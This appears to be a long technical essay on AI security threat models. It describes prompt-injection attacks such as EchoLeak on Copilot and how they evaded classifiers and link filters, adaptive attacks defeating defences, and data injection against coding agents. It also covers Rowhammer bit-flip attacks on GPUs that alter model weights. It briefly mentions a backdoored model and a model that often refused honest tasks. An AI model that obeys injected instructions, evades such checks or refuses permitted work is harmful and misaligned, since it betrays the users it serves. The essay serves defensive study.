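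Anthropic's reason also supports a narrower promise than the one at the start of the ladder, which was that outsiders do not obtain the model. The narrower promise is that nobody whom the model would make much more dangerous will steal it. A state that steals the weights breaks the broader promise even if it gains no new weapon. It may also publish the weights or lose them to a criminal group that the standard did cover. Excluding an actor is therefore defensible if the developer also states what would follow if that actor stole the weights. Otherwise, readers can easily mistake a limit on the developer's effort for a judgment about the danger.

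*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) addresses the excluded part. It sets out requirements for data centres that could "plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the most capable institutions. The modest wording is appropriate because a company cannot hire a thousand people with secret methods to test its defences.

### Disclosure without a thief

A company can also expose its secrets by mistake. In 2020 an AI research team at Microsoft published a link for downloading its open-source models. The link's permissions were set wrongly, so it gave anyone access to the team's entire storage account. The account held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers containing passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. The security company Wiz found the link in 2023 and reported it to Microsoft, which disabled it within two days and confirmed the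 error. Microsoft said no customer data was exposed.

The same mistake could expose a commercial language model's weights, though this case did not involve any. In the terms of the security contract, the wrong setting is a disturbance, and no attacker had to defeat a defence. None of RAND's five classes describes it, because it required no budget. The link also let its users overwrite files, so a failure of confidentiality let strangers alter models that other people might download.

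Errors of this kind occur at a rate a company can measure, which makes them easier to manage than spies. A company can count its configuration errors each month, scan every package before release, make links expire quickly by default, and keep fewer copies of the weights. RAND lists both configuration errors and extra, less secure copies among the ways attackers bypass a security system entirely.

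People also leak secrets by accident. Participants in the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered human weaknesses highly exploitable by all five classes of attacker, and the study lists casual conversations, conference talks and social occasions as major risks. For example, an engineer who mentions a training method to a friend at another company unintentionally breaks a promise of confidentiality.

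Attackers still matter because they can wait for the accident. Criminals and researchers constantly search the internet for open storage, so they see the disturbance before they act, like the attacker who could read the mail servers' status page. The longer a link stays open, the more people have a chance to find it.

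## An assistant that reads email and web pages

An outsider with no account at a company may be able to reach its files through an employee's AI assistant. Such an assistant reads the employee's email, looks things up on the web, and can often send messages or change documents, all with the employee's permissions. Strangers write some of the text it reads, and if the assistant follows instructions that a stranger has put there, the stranger acts with the employee's access. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a direct form, in which the user types the hostile instructions, from an indirect form, in which an adversary places them in an email, web page or document, and only the indirect form lets an outsider use the assistant against its user.

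The adversary in this threat model may control only a single email, product review or web page that the assistant might open. NIST calls this capability resource control. The adversary doesn't need to know the model's parameters, and their only access is through the assistant. They can easily send another email, but they usually can't see what the assistant did with the last one. The security goal is that the assistant does only what its user intends, whatever text it reads.

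Prompt injection works because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens. Other software keeps commands and data apart. A database can accept a query separately from the values that go into it, so it treats a customer's name as data even if the name looks like a command. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that language models have no such separation. A developer can mark the email as data and train the model to respect the mark, but this only makes the model less likely to obey the email.

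A blanket ban on following instructions found in email would also make the assistant less useful, because a user may reasonably ask it to "do what Maria asks in her last message". In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) object to definitions that count every instruction inside a document as an attack, because an instruction may come from an authorised person and serve the user's task.

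### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler on a shared computer. It had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. A user who lacked that permission told the compiler to save its debugging output under the name of the billing file in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. It holds authority from one party, takes requests from another, and cannot tell whose authority to use for a request.

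An office assistant can be confused in the same way. If an outsider's email contains instructions to fetch a confidential file and the assistant follows them, every access check passes, because the file server receives a valid login on behalf of an employee who may read the file. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions its holder may take, and that security teams must verify on whose behalf an agent acts. With Hardy's compiler, the user could solve the problem by supplying permission to write a file along with the file's name, and the compiler would use only that permission. An assistant has no equivalent fix, because the employee's request and the outsider's both arrive as text.

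### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's own mail, files and chats. Researchers at the security company Aim found that one email from outside the company could make Copilot leak this material, and named the flaw EchoLeak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim told Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished a patch in May, and Aim published its findings on 11 June. The details come from Aim's own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025).

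Anyone who could email an employee could write the hostile text. Only employees could use Copilot, but it searched their mailboxes for material relevant to each question. Aim's test email was long, with sections on common office topics such as onboarding and leave, and it repeated the instructions in each section so that many different questions would retrieve it. The employee had to ask Copilot about one of those topics but didn't have to open the email or click on anything, which is why Aim called the attack "zero-click".

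The attacker could reach whatever Copilot had in its context when it answered, including the conversation so far, the emails, documents and chat messages it had retrieved, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. In the email, the attacker instructed Copilot to pick out the most sensitive item, so the attack required no knowledge of the company's files.

Copilot put the secret into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser fetched the image automatically, which sent the secret to the attacker's server.

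Microsoft had four protections against this, and the attack got past all of them. A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection, but the email's instructions were written as if for a human reader and never mentioned AI. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but missed a less common way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved domains, but one of these, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch an outside address on request. Copilot normally cited its sources, but the email included an instruction never to refer to it. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, note that an attacker who got past only the classifier and the link removal would still have needed the employee to click the link.

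The Teams service was a second confused deputy, because the browser trusted it as part of Microsoft but it made requests on an outsider's behalf. The case also shows why a threat model should list every route by which data can leave, including routes through other products.

Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, so EchoLeak is evidence of a possible attack rather than an actual theft. Ravia adds that, to Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack. His broader claim that existing safeguards do not cover such attacks should be treated with some caution, because his company sells protection against them.

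### Teaching the model to resist

Developers can defend against prompt injection by making the model, or a filter in front of it, recognise and ignore hostile instructions. They add warnings to the prompt, train the model on examples of attacks, or screen incoming text with a smaller model. Most of these defences let through almost no attacks in their original tests, but Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested twelve of them in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) and got past them all.

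The difference came from the assumed attacker. The original evaluations mostly used a fixed list of known attack texts, or a general search program that had a small budget and was not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker who adapts to the defence and has a lot of computing power. They considered attackers with full access to the model, those who see only its output probabilities, and those who see only its output text. Some of their attacks came from programs that propose texts, score the results and improve on the best ones. Others came from more than 500 people in an online competition.

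| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by its origin | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against attacks | Every case tested |
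| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate model | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate model | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again on a dummy task and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

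RPO and Circuit Breakers are mainly defences against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get around the developer's rules. Nasr and colleagues tested the other ten against prompt injection. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as little as 1 percent of fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2 percent. The new figures come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Zhan, Fang and colleagues had earlier bypassed eight defences, with success rates above 50 percent, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*.

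Someone who emails a stranger's assistant has fewer advantages than these attackers. For example, the search program that attacked the filters received a filter's confidence score after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues asked whether anyone could break a defence, and deliberately left aside how much work it would take. Their percentages measure success after a search, and a single improvised email is probably much less likely to work.

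However, an attacker can do the search elsewhere. Of the four filters, only Model Armor is proprietary, and anyone who can buy the same assistant can try thousands of texts on their own account and send the victim only the one that worked. Human attackers may not even need the search program. On a selected set of scenarios, it succeeded in 69 percent, while the competition's participants together succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, which seems right as long as the owner promises protection only against those attackers.

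### Rates for newer models

Newer models resist fixed attacks much better than older models do, even without an added defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks, with several agents sharing the work. They paired every legitimate task with every hostile goal in the same group, which gave 949 cases for each model.

| Model | Honest tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL in each agent |
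|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL is a defence that works outside the model. Without it, GPT-5.5 had the best result on honest tasks, and no attack on it succeeded. But a model can have a low attack success rate for reasons other than resistance to attacks. Flash Lite completed barely a quarter of the honest tasks, so it may have been unable to carry out the attacker's tasks. Fable 5 often refused honest tasks in this benchmark, and the same caution may have lowered the success rate of attacks on it.

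Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's zero as immunity, because the attacks were not adaptive. They also cite a large public competition in which attacks succeeded against every leading model tested. The zero is also consistent with a true rate of up to 0.4 percent on the same attacks. As with repeated attempts at theft, the chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts. If each of 100 emails had an independent 0.4 percent chance of success, the probability that at least one would succeed is 33 percent. At Fable 5's rate of 1.5 percent, it is 78 percent. Real attempts are not independent, so the probability may be lower if the attacker repeats a text that has failed, or higher if the attacker learns from each failure.

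In Jain, Hartmann and Li's *Adaptive Adversaries*, attacks succeeded in 0 to 1 percent of cases when only the first attempt counted. The benchmark was built for attackers who read each reply and try again, so a first-attempt score describes a weaker adversary. Even a rate over many attempts does not establish the probabilistic contract, because the contract bounds the success of the best plan in S, while a benchmark reports the average over the plans it includes.

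*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own attacks, compared them with fixed attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro. With no defence, fixed attacks succeeded less than 10 percent of the time, and the PIGuard filter reduced this to zero. Generated attacks got past PIGuard 8.2 percent of the time, more often than fixed attacks succeeded without the filter. PIGuard also reduced the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed from 89.5 to 54.4 percent, because a filter that blocks suspicious text can also block harmless text.

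Attacks in the benchmark also succeeded more often when users left more to the agent. On banking tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the generated attacks succeeded 66.7 percent of the time when the user left the choice of action open and 13.9 percent when the user specified everything. There were few tasks, but the pattern makes sense because an agent with an open task has to take some direction from what it reads, and a hostile instruction can look like part of the task.

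### Assuming that the attack succeeds

The other answer is to assume that an attacker already controls the model and to limit what the model can reach, so that a successful injection does little harm. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares the model to an untrusted program running on an operating system. The model may request any action, but a separate program, the reference monitor, checks each request against a written policy before the action runs. A hostile request that the monitor blocks does not violate the system's security guarantee.

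The monitor has to cover every route to the outside. The paper describes a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which asked for the user's approval before running many commands that can send data out, but not before running a simple network test that looks up an address. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the assistant read secret keys and include them in the address, and the lookup would then send them to the attacker. The paper analyses eleven real attacks on agents and finds that in every one the system failed to control where information could flow.

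This approach moves the trust to the operating system, the sandbox that isolates the agent, the monitor and the policy, which all have to be correct. The policy is the hardest to get right, because an assistant's task changes with every request, and somebody has to translate each request from ordinary language into exact permissions. If another language model does the translation, security depends on that model's error rate.

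Labels that record where each piece of data came from can help the monitor stop private data from going to strangers. But a language model mixes its inputs, so an answer has to carry the labels of everything the model read unless someone can show which inputs influenced it. Before long, almost every text in the system is labeled both private and untrusted.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

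A simpler approach is to look at which abilities an agent combines. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) lists three that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. If any one is missing, the agent has no private data to leak, no hostile instructions to follow, or no way to send the data out. Willison counted EchoLeak as another instance, after similar attacks on a dozen products.

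Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy input
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change things or communicate externally

A person or another reliable check must approve the actions of an agent that needs all three properties. Meta's properties are broader than Willison's because they cover sabotage, such as deleting files on a stranger's instruction, as well as data theft.

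Meta's example, an assistant that reads its user's inbox and sends replies, has all three properties. The developer could remove [A] by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, remove [B] by running it in a test environment without real data, or restrict [C] by letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or after the user has approved the draft.

The rule is simple, but applying it requires knowing which properties an agent has. Microsoft had tried to block Copilot's external communication, so a reviewer might have concluded that it had only [A] and [B], but the Teams service also gave it [C]. The trusted senders are also a weak point, since a friend can forward a hostile message or lose control of their account.

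Memory makes it harder to define a session. In one of the eleven attacks, the attacker used a document to write instructions into ChatGPT's long-term memory, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker. A session that reads only trusted mail still has property [A] if it loads a memory that an earlier session saved from untrusted content. Meta also acknowledges that users may approve warnings without reading them. Even a careful approval can be out of date by the time the agent acts.

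### CaMeL and its cost

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets an agent use untrusted text without letting that text choose its actions. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to summarise meeting notes and send the summary to Ana. A privileged model receives this request and descriptions of the available tools, but never the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, passes them to a quarantined model to summarise, and sends the result to Ana. If the notes contain an instruction to email an outsider, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it has no tools and can only change the wording of the summary.

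This protects what Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can influence which of the program's existing branches the agent takes, but it cannot add a new one. However, if the program takes Ana's address from the notes, whoever altered the notes can still choose the recipient without changing the plan. CaMeL therefore also runs the program in an interpreter that tracks where each value came from and can apply a policy before each tool call. For example, it can refuse to send private data to an address that came from an untrusted document.

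*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. But Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the same five models. They used 112 industrial maintenance tasks, which a coordinating agent divided among four others. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. Ilia Shumailov helped design CaMeL and also helped measure this loss, so hostility to the method is an unlikely explanation. The figures apply to teams of agents, and a single assistant may lose less.

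Most failures occurred because the privileged model has to write its program before it sees any data. An ordinary agent can open a file, find that it needs another and fetch it, but with CaMeL the agent can do this only if the program already includes that step. Some agents also received data for a slightly different machine or period than they had requested, and their programs continued with it. Stronger models write programs that cover more possibilities, which may be why they lost less performance.

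Although CaMeL limits the model from outside, it still depends on the privileged model being honest whenever it sees no hostile text. If someone had planted a backdoor in that model during training, it could write a hostile program in response to an ordinary request, and only the policies could stop that program. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without any policies. They also report that others found a weakness in the interpreter, which can leave a value marked as trusted even though it depends on an untrusted condition.

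### Where untrusted text gets through

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent and can fail when several work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of all job applicants to a colleague over a chat service. A record in the applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the coordinating agent both followed their plans, but the coordinator pasted the summary into its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message, including the summary, as its user's request and emailed the applicants' data to the outside address.

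All the attacks that still succeeded in the table's last column worked this way. The remedy was to pass instructions and data between agents separately, so that no agent's privileged model receives another agent's untrusted data. In the tests, this stopped every attack but lowered the completion rate for maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points.

False data is harder to stop than false instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an email whose body imitates the format in which the assistant receives messages. The model mistakes part of the body for a separate email from a colleague. The assistant still does what its user asked, but it treats the attacker's text as the colleague's. The attacker has to know the format, and Choi and colleagues consider that realistic.

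The attack was demonstrated on three programming assistants, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. A user asks the assistant to apply a fix that a project's maintainer has recommended in a public discussion. A stranger has posted a comment there that imitates the maintainer's, and the assistant runs the stranger's command. All three assistants asked for approval first, but they described the command as the maintainer's fix, so even a careful user would have had little reason to refuse.

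Splitting the work between two models, as CaMeL does, is not enough to prevent such attacks, because it separates instructions from data but not trusted data from untrusted data. Choi and colleagues tested leading agent defences and found that injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7 percent of the time, while injected data succeeded up to 50 percent of the time. They think tracking where each piece of data came from could prevent the attacks, because the mail server has a record of who really sent each message even if the model has been misled. Someone would have to write a policy that uses this information for every kind of data the assistant handles.

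### Harm within permission

Both answers have trouble with an action that the user has allowed but would not have wanted. Siu and colleagues use the example of deleting a file. The user may have asked for the deletion as cleanup, or a stranger may have prompted it to destroy data. The command and the file can be the same in both cases, so a monitor that checks only the command cannot tell them apart.

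According to Siu and colleagues, a complete check would have to establish that the agent is pursuing an authorised goal, that the action serves this goal, that the instruction came from an authenticated source, and that the flow of information respects everyone's permissions. This requires knowing which inputs caused the model to act. They define idealised functions that would answer these questions, but acknowledge that perfect versions may not exist in practice. A second language model can estimate the answers, but an attacker may be able to mislead it as well.

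Suppose an assistant is allowed to file and archive its user's mail. A supplier's competitor sends a message that gets the assistant to archive every offer from that supplier. No data leaves the company, and the assistant never exceeds its permissions. A rule against archiving would stop the attack, but it would also make the assistant much less useful. Here the user depends on the model not to follow hostile instructions in the mail it reads. A model error could have the same effect without any hostile text.

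If the model's resistance is the only defense and it gives way once in a thousand attempts, the attacker who succeeds gets everything the assistant can reach. Limiting the assistant's reach caps that loss, however often the model gives way. In the archiving example, the owner could let the assistant archive mail but never delete it, and the user could get a daily list of what was archived. The competitor's message might still work, but the user could find the offers the same day and put them back.

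## Accelerator hardware: chance bit flips and chosen ones

Every defence described so far relies on hardware that runs its software correctly. A monitor can't reliably check an assistant's actions if the chip running it makes errors in the check, and a model may lose its resistance to hostile text if some of its weights change in memory. Most models run on accelerators, chips that do many multiplications at once, and most accelerators are graphics processors (GPUs). The owner needs them to store the intended weights and perform the intended computations.

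A single flipped bit can break this promise. A memory cell that held a 0 changes to a 1, or a circuit outputs a 1 instead of a 0. Either a defect in the chip or a hostile program that shares the chip with its victim can cause this. The physical event is the same, but accidental and deliberate flips differ in which bits change, how many, and when.

### Silent data corruption

In silent data corruption, a hardware fault makes a program produce wrong output without crashing or reporting an error. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 5,000 in every million chips in Google's data centres turn out to be defective after passing the manufacturer's tests, at least ten times what the industry expects. About 1,000 in a million corrupt data silently. This second rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across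 eleven hardware platforms, and the true numbers may be higher because tests miss some defects.

A defective chip also keeps making errors. Google checked training jobs on accelerators it knew to be defective and found a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one per chip every 45 days. Stray particles, the textbook cause of flipped bits, produce errors far less often.

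Training a large model occupies thousands of accelerators for weeks or months, so even rare defects matter. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training those models, covers 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs. Meta counted 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, and attributed six of the unexpected ones (1.4 percent) to silent data corruption, or one every nine days. Google's estimate for its Gemini models was similar, at one event every week or two, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). At Google's rates for chips, Meta would have had about 16 defective chips among its 16,000 and about 19 wrong outputs in 54 days. This prediction is rough because the two companies use different chips and remove the bad ones they find. Meta also counted only corruption that somebody noticed, which may explain part of the gap.

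A later training job at Meta used about 32,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) attributes 37 of the job's 678 unexpected interruptions, or 5.5 percent, to silent corruption and other numerical errors. This category is broader than the earlier one, so the rise from 1.4 percent does not show that the hardware got worse. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, and each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million.

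Testing every machine before the job starts does not prevent this. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports on machines that passed their tests, took part in training, and failed the same tests afterwards.

### One flipped bit in a 16-bit number

The harm depends on which bit flips. A common 16-bit format for weights has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. If e is the exponent bits read as a whole number and f is the fraction bits read the same way, then for ordinary values

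*value = ± 2ᵉ⁻¹⁵ × (1 + f ÷ 1,024).*

For the weight 0.5, e is 14 (01110 in binary) and f is 0. Flipping the lowest fraction bit makes f equal to 1, and the weight becomes 0.5 × (1 + 1/1,024), or about 0.5005. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns 01110 into 11110, which is 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768.

| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.5005 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
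| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| One of the three middle exponent bits | 0.125, 0.031 or 0.002 |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 |

Fifteen of the sixteen possible flips leave a number between −0.5 and 1, which a network with millions of weights will usually tolerate. If every bit is equally likely to flip, a random flip has a one in sixteen chance of being the worst one. Formats with more exponent bits allow even larger errors. In bfloat16, which has eight, the same flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

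Defects in the computing circuits may hit the worst bit even less often. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent defects in individual logic gates of a data-centre GPU. When a defect flipped some of a number's bits, the exponent bits were the least affected. About half of all corrupted values became zero. But these are averages, and chance can also produce enormous values, as it did for the 32 parameters in Meta's job.

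### GPUHammer

Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells. Accessing one row very frequently can drain charge from nearby rows until some of their bits flip, an effect called Rowhammer. Researchers had known about it in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade when Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, demonstrated it on a separate graphics card, the Nvidia RTX A6000. This workstation GPU, which cloud companies also rent out, has 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory.

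The threat model has an attacker and a victim who take turns on the same GPU. The attacker can run programs with an ordinary user's rights but has no permission to read or write the victim's data. The threat model also assumes that the owner has switched off the GPU's error correction, and that the software that hands out memory reuses it so predictably that the attacker can get the victim's weights placed on cells known to flip. The attacker can then influence the weights without direct access to them.

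The attack produced eight flips in the four sections of memory, called banks, that the researchers tested, which was enough to ruin five well-known image classifiers. When a flip landed on the highest exponent bit of one weight, the accuracy of ResNet50 fell from 80.26 percent to 0.08 percent with one vulnerable cell and to 0.02 percent with another. When it landed on a fraction bit, no classifier lost as much as 0.1 percentage points. Each figure is the worst of 50 attempts on different weights, but with the first of those two cells, the classifiers had lost over 99 percent of their accuracy on average after eight attempts.

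The attacker could not freely choose which bits to flip, because the vulnerable cells have fixed positions. Two of the four cells used in the experiment lined up with the highest exponent bit and two with fraction bits. None of the eight vulnerable cells lined up with the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit weight. Lin and colleagues also cite an earlier simulation in which almost half of a network's weights were vulnerable to a flip of the highest exponent bit. A random flip in a 16-bit weight has a one in sixteen chance of hitting that bit, so roughly one random flip in 32 would do serious damage. Aiming therefore makes a single flip at most about thirty times as harmful. The attacker probably gains more from being able to cause flips on demand.

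The same method produced no flips on the A100, a data-centre GPU with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), or on the RTX 3080, a laptop GPU. Meta trained Llama 3 on GPUs that also use HBM. GPUHammer is therefore evidence of a threat to shared workstation GPUs that run trained models, but much weaker evidence of a threat to large training runs.

### The attacks of 2026

Three more attacks, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, followed in April 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reported that GPUBreach corrupts the GPU's page tables, which record where each program's data lies in memory. An ordinary program can then read and write other programs' data on the GPU, and take over the whole computer by exploiting bugs in Nvidia's driver. GPUBreach works even when the IOMMU, a unit that limits which parts of the computer's main memory a device can use, is on. GDDRHammer and GeForge can also reach main memory, but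 only if the IOMMU is off, which is the default setting according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*.

GPUBreach also breaks the part of the promise that concerns computations. The researchers changed one branch in the code of Nvidia's matrix arithmetic library while it was in GPU memory. In a statement quoted in Security Affairs' *GPUBreach exploit uses GPU memory bit-flips to achieve full system takeover*, they say this reduced a model's accuracy from 80 percent to zero. An owner who compared the weights with the originals would have found no difference. The researchers also used the attack to leak a language model's weights, so bit flips can be used for theft as well as sabotage.

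A group that includes all three GPUHammer researchers then greatly increased the number of flips. The table uses the A6000 counts compiled in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026). Each team ran its own tests, so only the large differences mean much.

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte | What the attacker achieved |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Model accuracy close to zero |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the computer, with the IOMMU off |
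| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the computer, even with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Access to the computer's main memory, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Control of the computer, even with error correction on |

Nvidia responded to GPUHammer by advising customers to turn on error correction. After GPUBreach, Nvidia said it might update this advice, and Google offered a reward of $600, according to heise online's *GPUBreach*, which notes that Google sometimes pays $43,000 for serious flaws in its browser. The GPUThor team told Nvidia of its results on 29 April 2026. Nvidia asked the team to keep them secret until 25 August, when it planned to publish a security notice. Amir (2026), in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*, notes that Nvidia had by then spent a year presenting error correction as the answer.

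Researchers have demonstrated Rowhammer attacks on GPUs, but so far nobody is known to have used them maliciously. When GDDRHammer appeared, Sims found no reports of Rowhammer attacks outside research (*New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*). GPUThor caused no bit flips on the HBM cards its developers tested, or on newer GPUs with GDDR6.

### Why error correction needs rare, independent flips

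Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each word of data so that it can repair one flipped bit and detect two. A simple version would store every bit four times, so that a 0 becomes 0000 and a 1 becomes 1111. If one copy of a 0 flips, the memory reads 0001, which is closer to 0000 than to 1111, and restores the 0. If two flip, it reads 0011, which is equally close to both, so it can only report an error. If three flip, it reads 0111 and wrongly corrects it to 1111. Real codes use the same principle with far fewer extra bits. Lin and colleagues infer from their tests that Nvidia uses one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data.

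The guarantee covers one or two flips in a word, so its value depends on three flips being very unlikely and two being rare enough that the owner can tolerate the interruptions. Suppose that each bit in a 48-gigabyte memory has a one-in-a-trillion chance of flipping in any hour, that flips are independent, and that the memory repairs itself every hour. The memory will have a flip about every two and a half hours, but two flips in the same 16-byte word only about once in five million years. If flips are not independent, and one in a thousand brings a second flip in the same word, the owner will see an uncorrectable error every three or four months.

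Even independent flips defeat the code if there are enough of them. If k flips fall at random on N words, the expected number of words with two flips is about

*k² ÷ 2N,*

so ten times as many flips produce a hundred times as many double errors. GPUHammer's eight flips fell on about 34 million words, which gives a chance of roughly one in a million that any two would share a word. Error correction was a sound defence against that attack. The GPUThor team, working with error correction off, counted both the flips and the 16-byte words that contained two of them, in four banks on each of four GPUs. The table compares their counts with the formula.

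| GPU | Flips in four banks | Double flips expected by chance | Double flips found |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A5000 | about 94,400 | 265 | 306 |
| RTX A6000 | about 57,200 | 49 | 53 |
| RTX A4500 | about 18,800 | 10 | 15 |
| RTX A4000 | about 18,200 | 10 | 13 |

The counts are only slightly higher than they would be if flips were independent, perhaps because some parts of a memory are more vulnerable than others. The attack therefore defeats the code mainly by making flips common, and any clustering contributes little. The A5000 also had two words with three flips.

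The formula covers only the attacker's search for a word with two weak cells. Weak cells stay where they are, so an attacker who has found such a word can return to it and flip both cells again. The average rate of double errors across the memory then doesn't predict how often they occur in that word, which is why the contract gives a probability for chance flips but not for flips an adversary causes.

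With error correction on, Lin and colleagues produced 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption in four banks of an A6000. An uncorrectable error stops every program on this GPU until somebody resets it. The attack caused about one an hour, so with a typical repair time of 0.3 hours the machine would be unavailable for more than a fifth of the time. Detection also did not fully protect the results, because programs kept running for about 10 milliseconds after the memory had detected the error, long enough to use the corrupted data. In the silent case, three bits had flipped, and the memory treated them as a single error and changed a fourth, as in the example with four copies.

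Both kinds of error let an ordinary user's program take control of the computer, though the detected kind worked only with the IOMMU off. The researchers needed about four days to find suitable cells. They assumed a computer with a single customer for this test, so the threat is a program that exceeds its rights, not another customer on a shared GPU.

Accidental errors do not always meet the code's assumptions either. In simulations by Tung and colleagues, fewer than 40 percent of the corrupted values had only one flipped bit, and the corrupted values appeared at regular intervals in memory. Error correction cannot repair these values because the circuits produced the wrong numbers before the memory stored them, so the extra bits protect the wrong numbers.

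### Checks that work against both causes

Operators can monitor how many errors the memory has corrected. A sudden rise may mean a failing chip or an attack, and the operator can take the GPU out of service without knowing which. Lin and colleagues found that Nvidia's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. They also found that ordinary users can read it, which lets an attacker learn when a flip has occurred.

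A cryptographic hash, like those used to check downloaded datasets, can show whether the weights in memory still match the originals, whether an attacker or a chance fault changed them. After GPUBreach, an owner should hash the program code as well. The owner should compare the hashes on a separate machine, because an attacker who controls the computer can falsify the result. Hashing does not detect a change that someone makes and undoes between two checks, or errors in the arithmetic.

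The most general check on the arithmetic is to repeat it. Salpekar and colleagues made training give exactly the same result on every run, so a server whose result differs must be faulty. The method would also expose an attacker who controls only one of the servers. Repeating every calculation doubles the computation, so Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, repeat only the latest training step, and only when an update looks suspicious. This limited the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. For whole-number arithmetic, *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes exact checksums that identify the faulty GPU and the wrong value. Because the arithmetic involves no rounding, the check needs no threshold below which an error could go undetected.

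Checks that look for unusual values take less computation but are less reliable. A common one looks for infinities and "not a number" values. Together, these made up only about 1 percent of the corrupted values in simulations by Tung and colleagues. *TrainSDC* (2026) tests a more refined alarm on two small language models. It caught 71 percent of the injected faults in one and 63 percent in the other, with one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. It caught just over 40 percent of faults that corrupted only ten values. These rates apply only to accidental faults, since an adversary could stay below the alarm's threshold.

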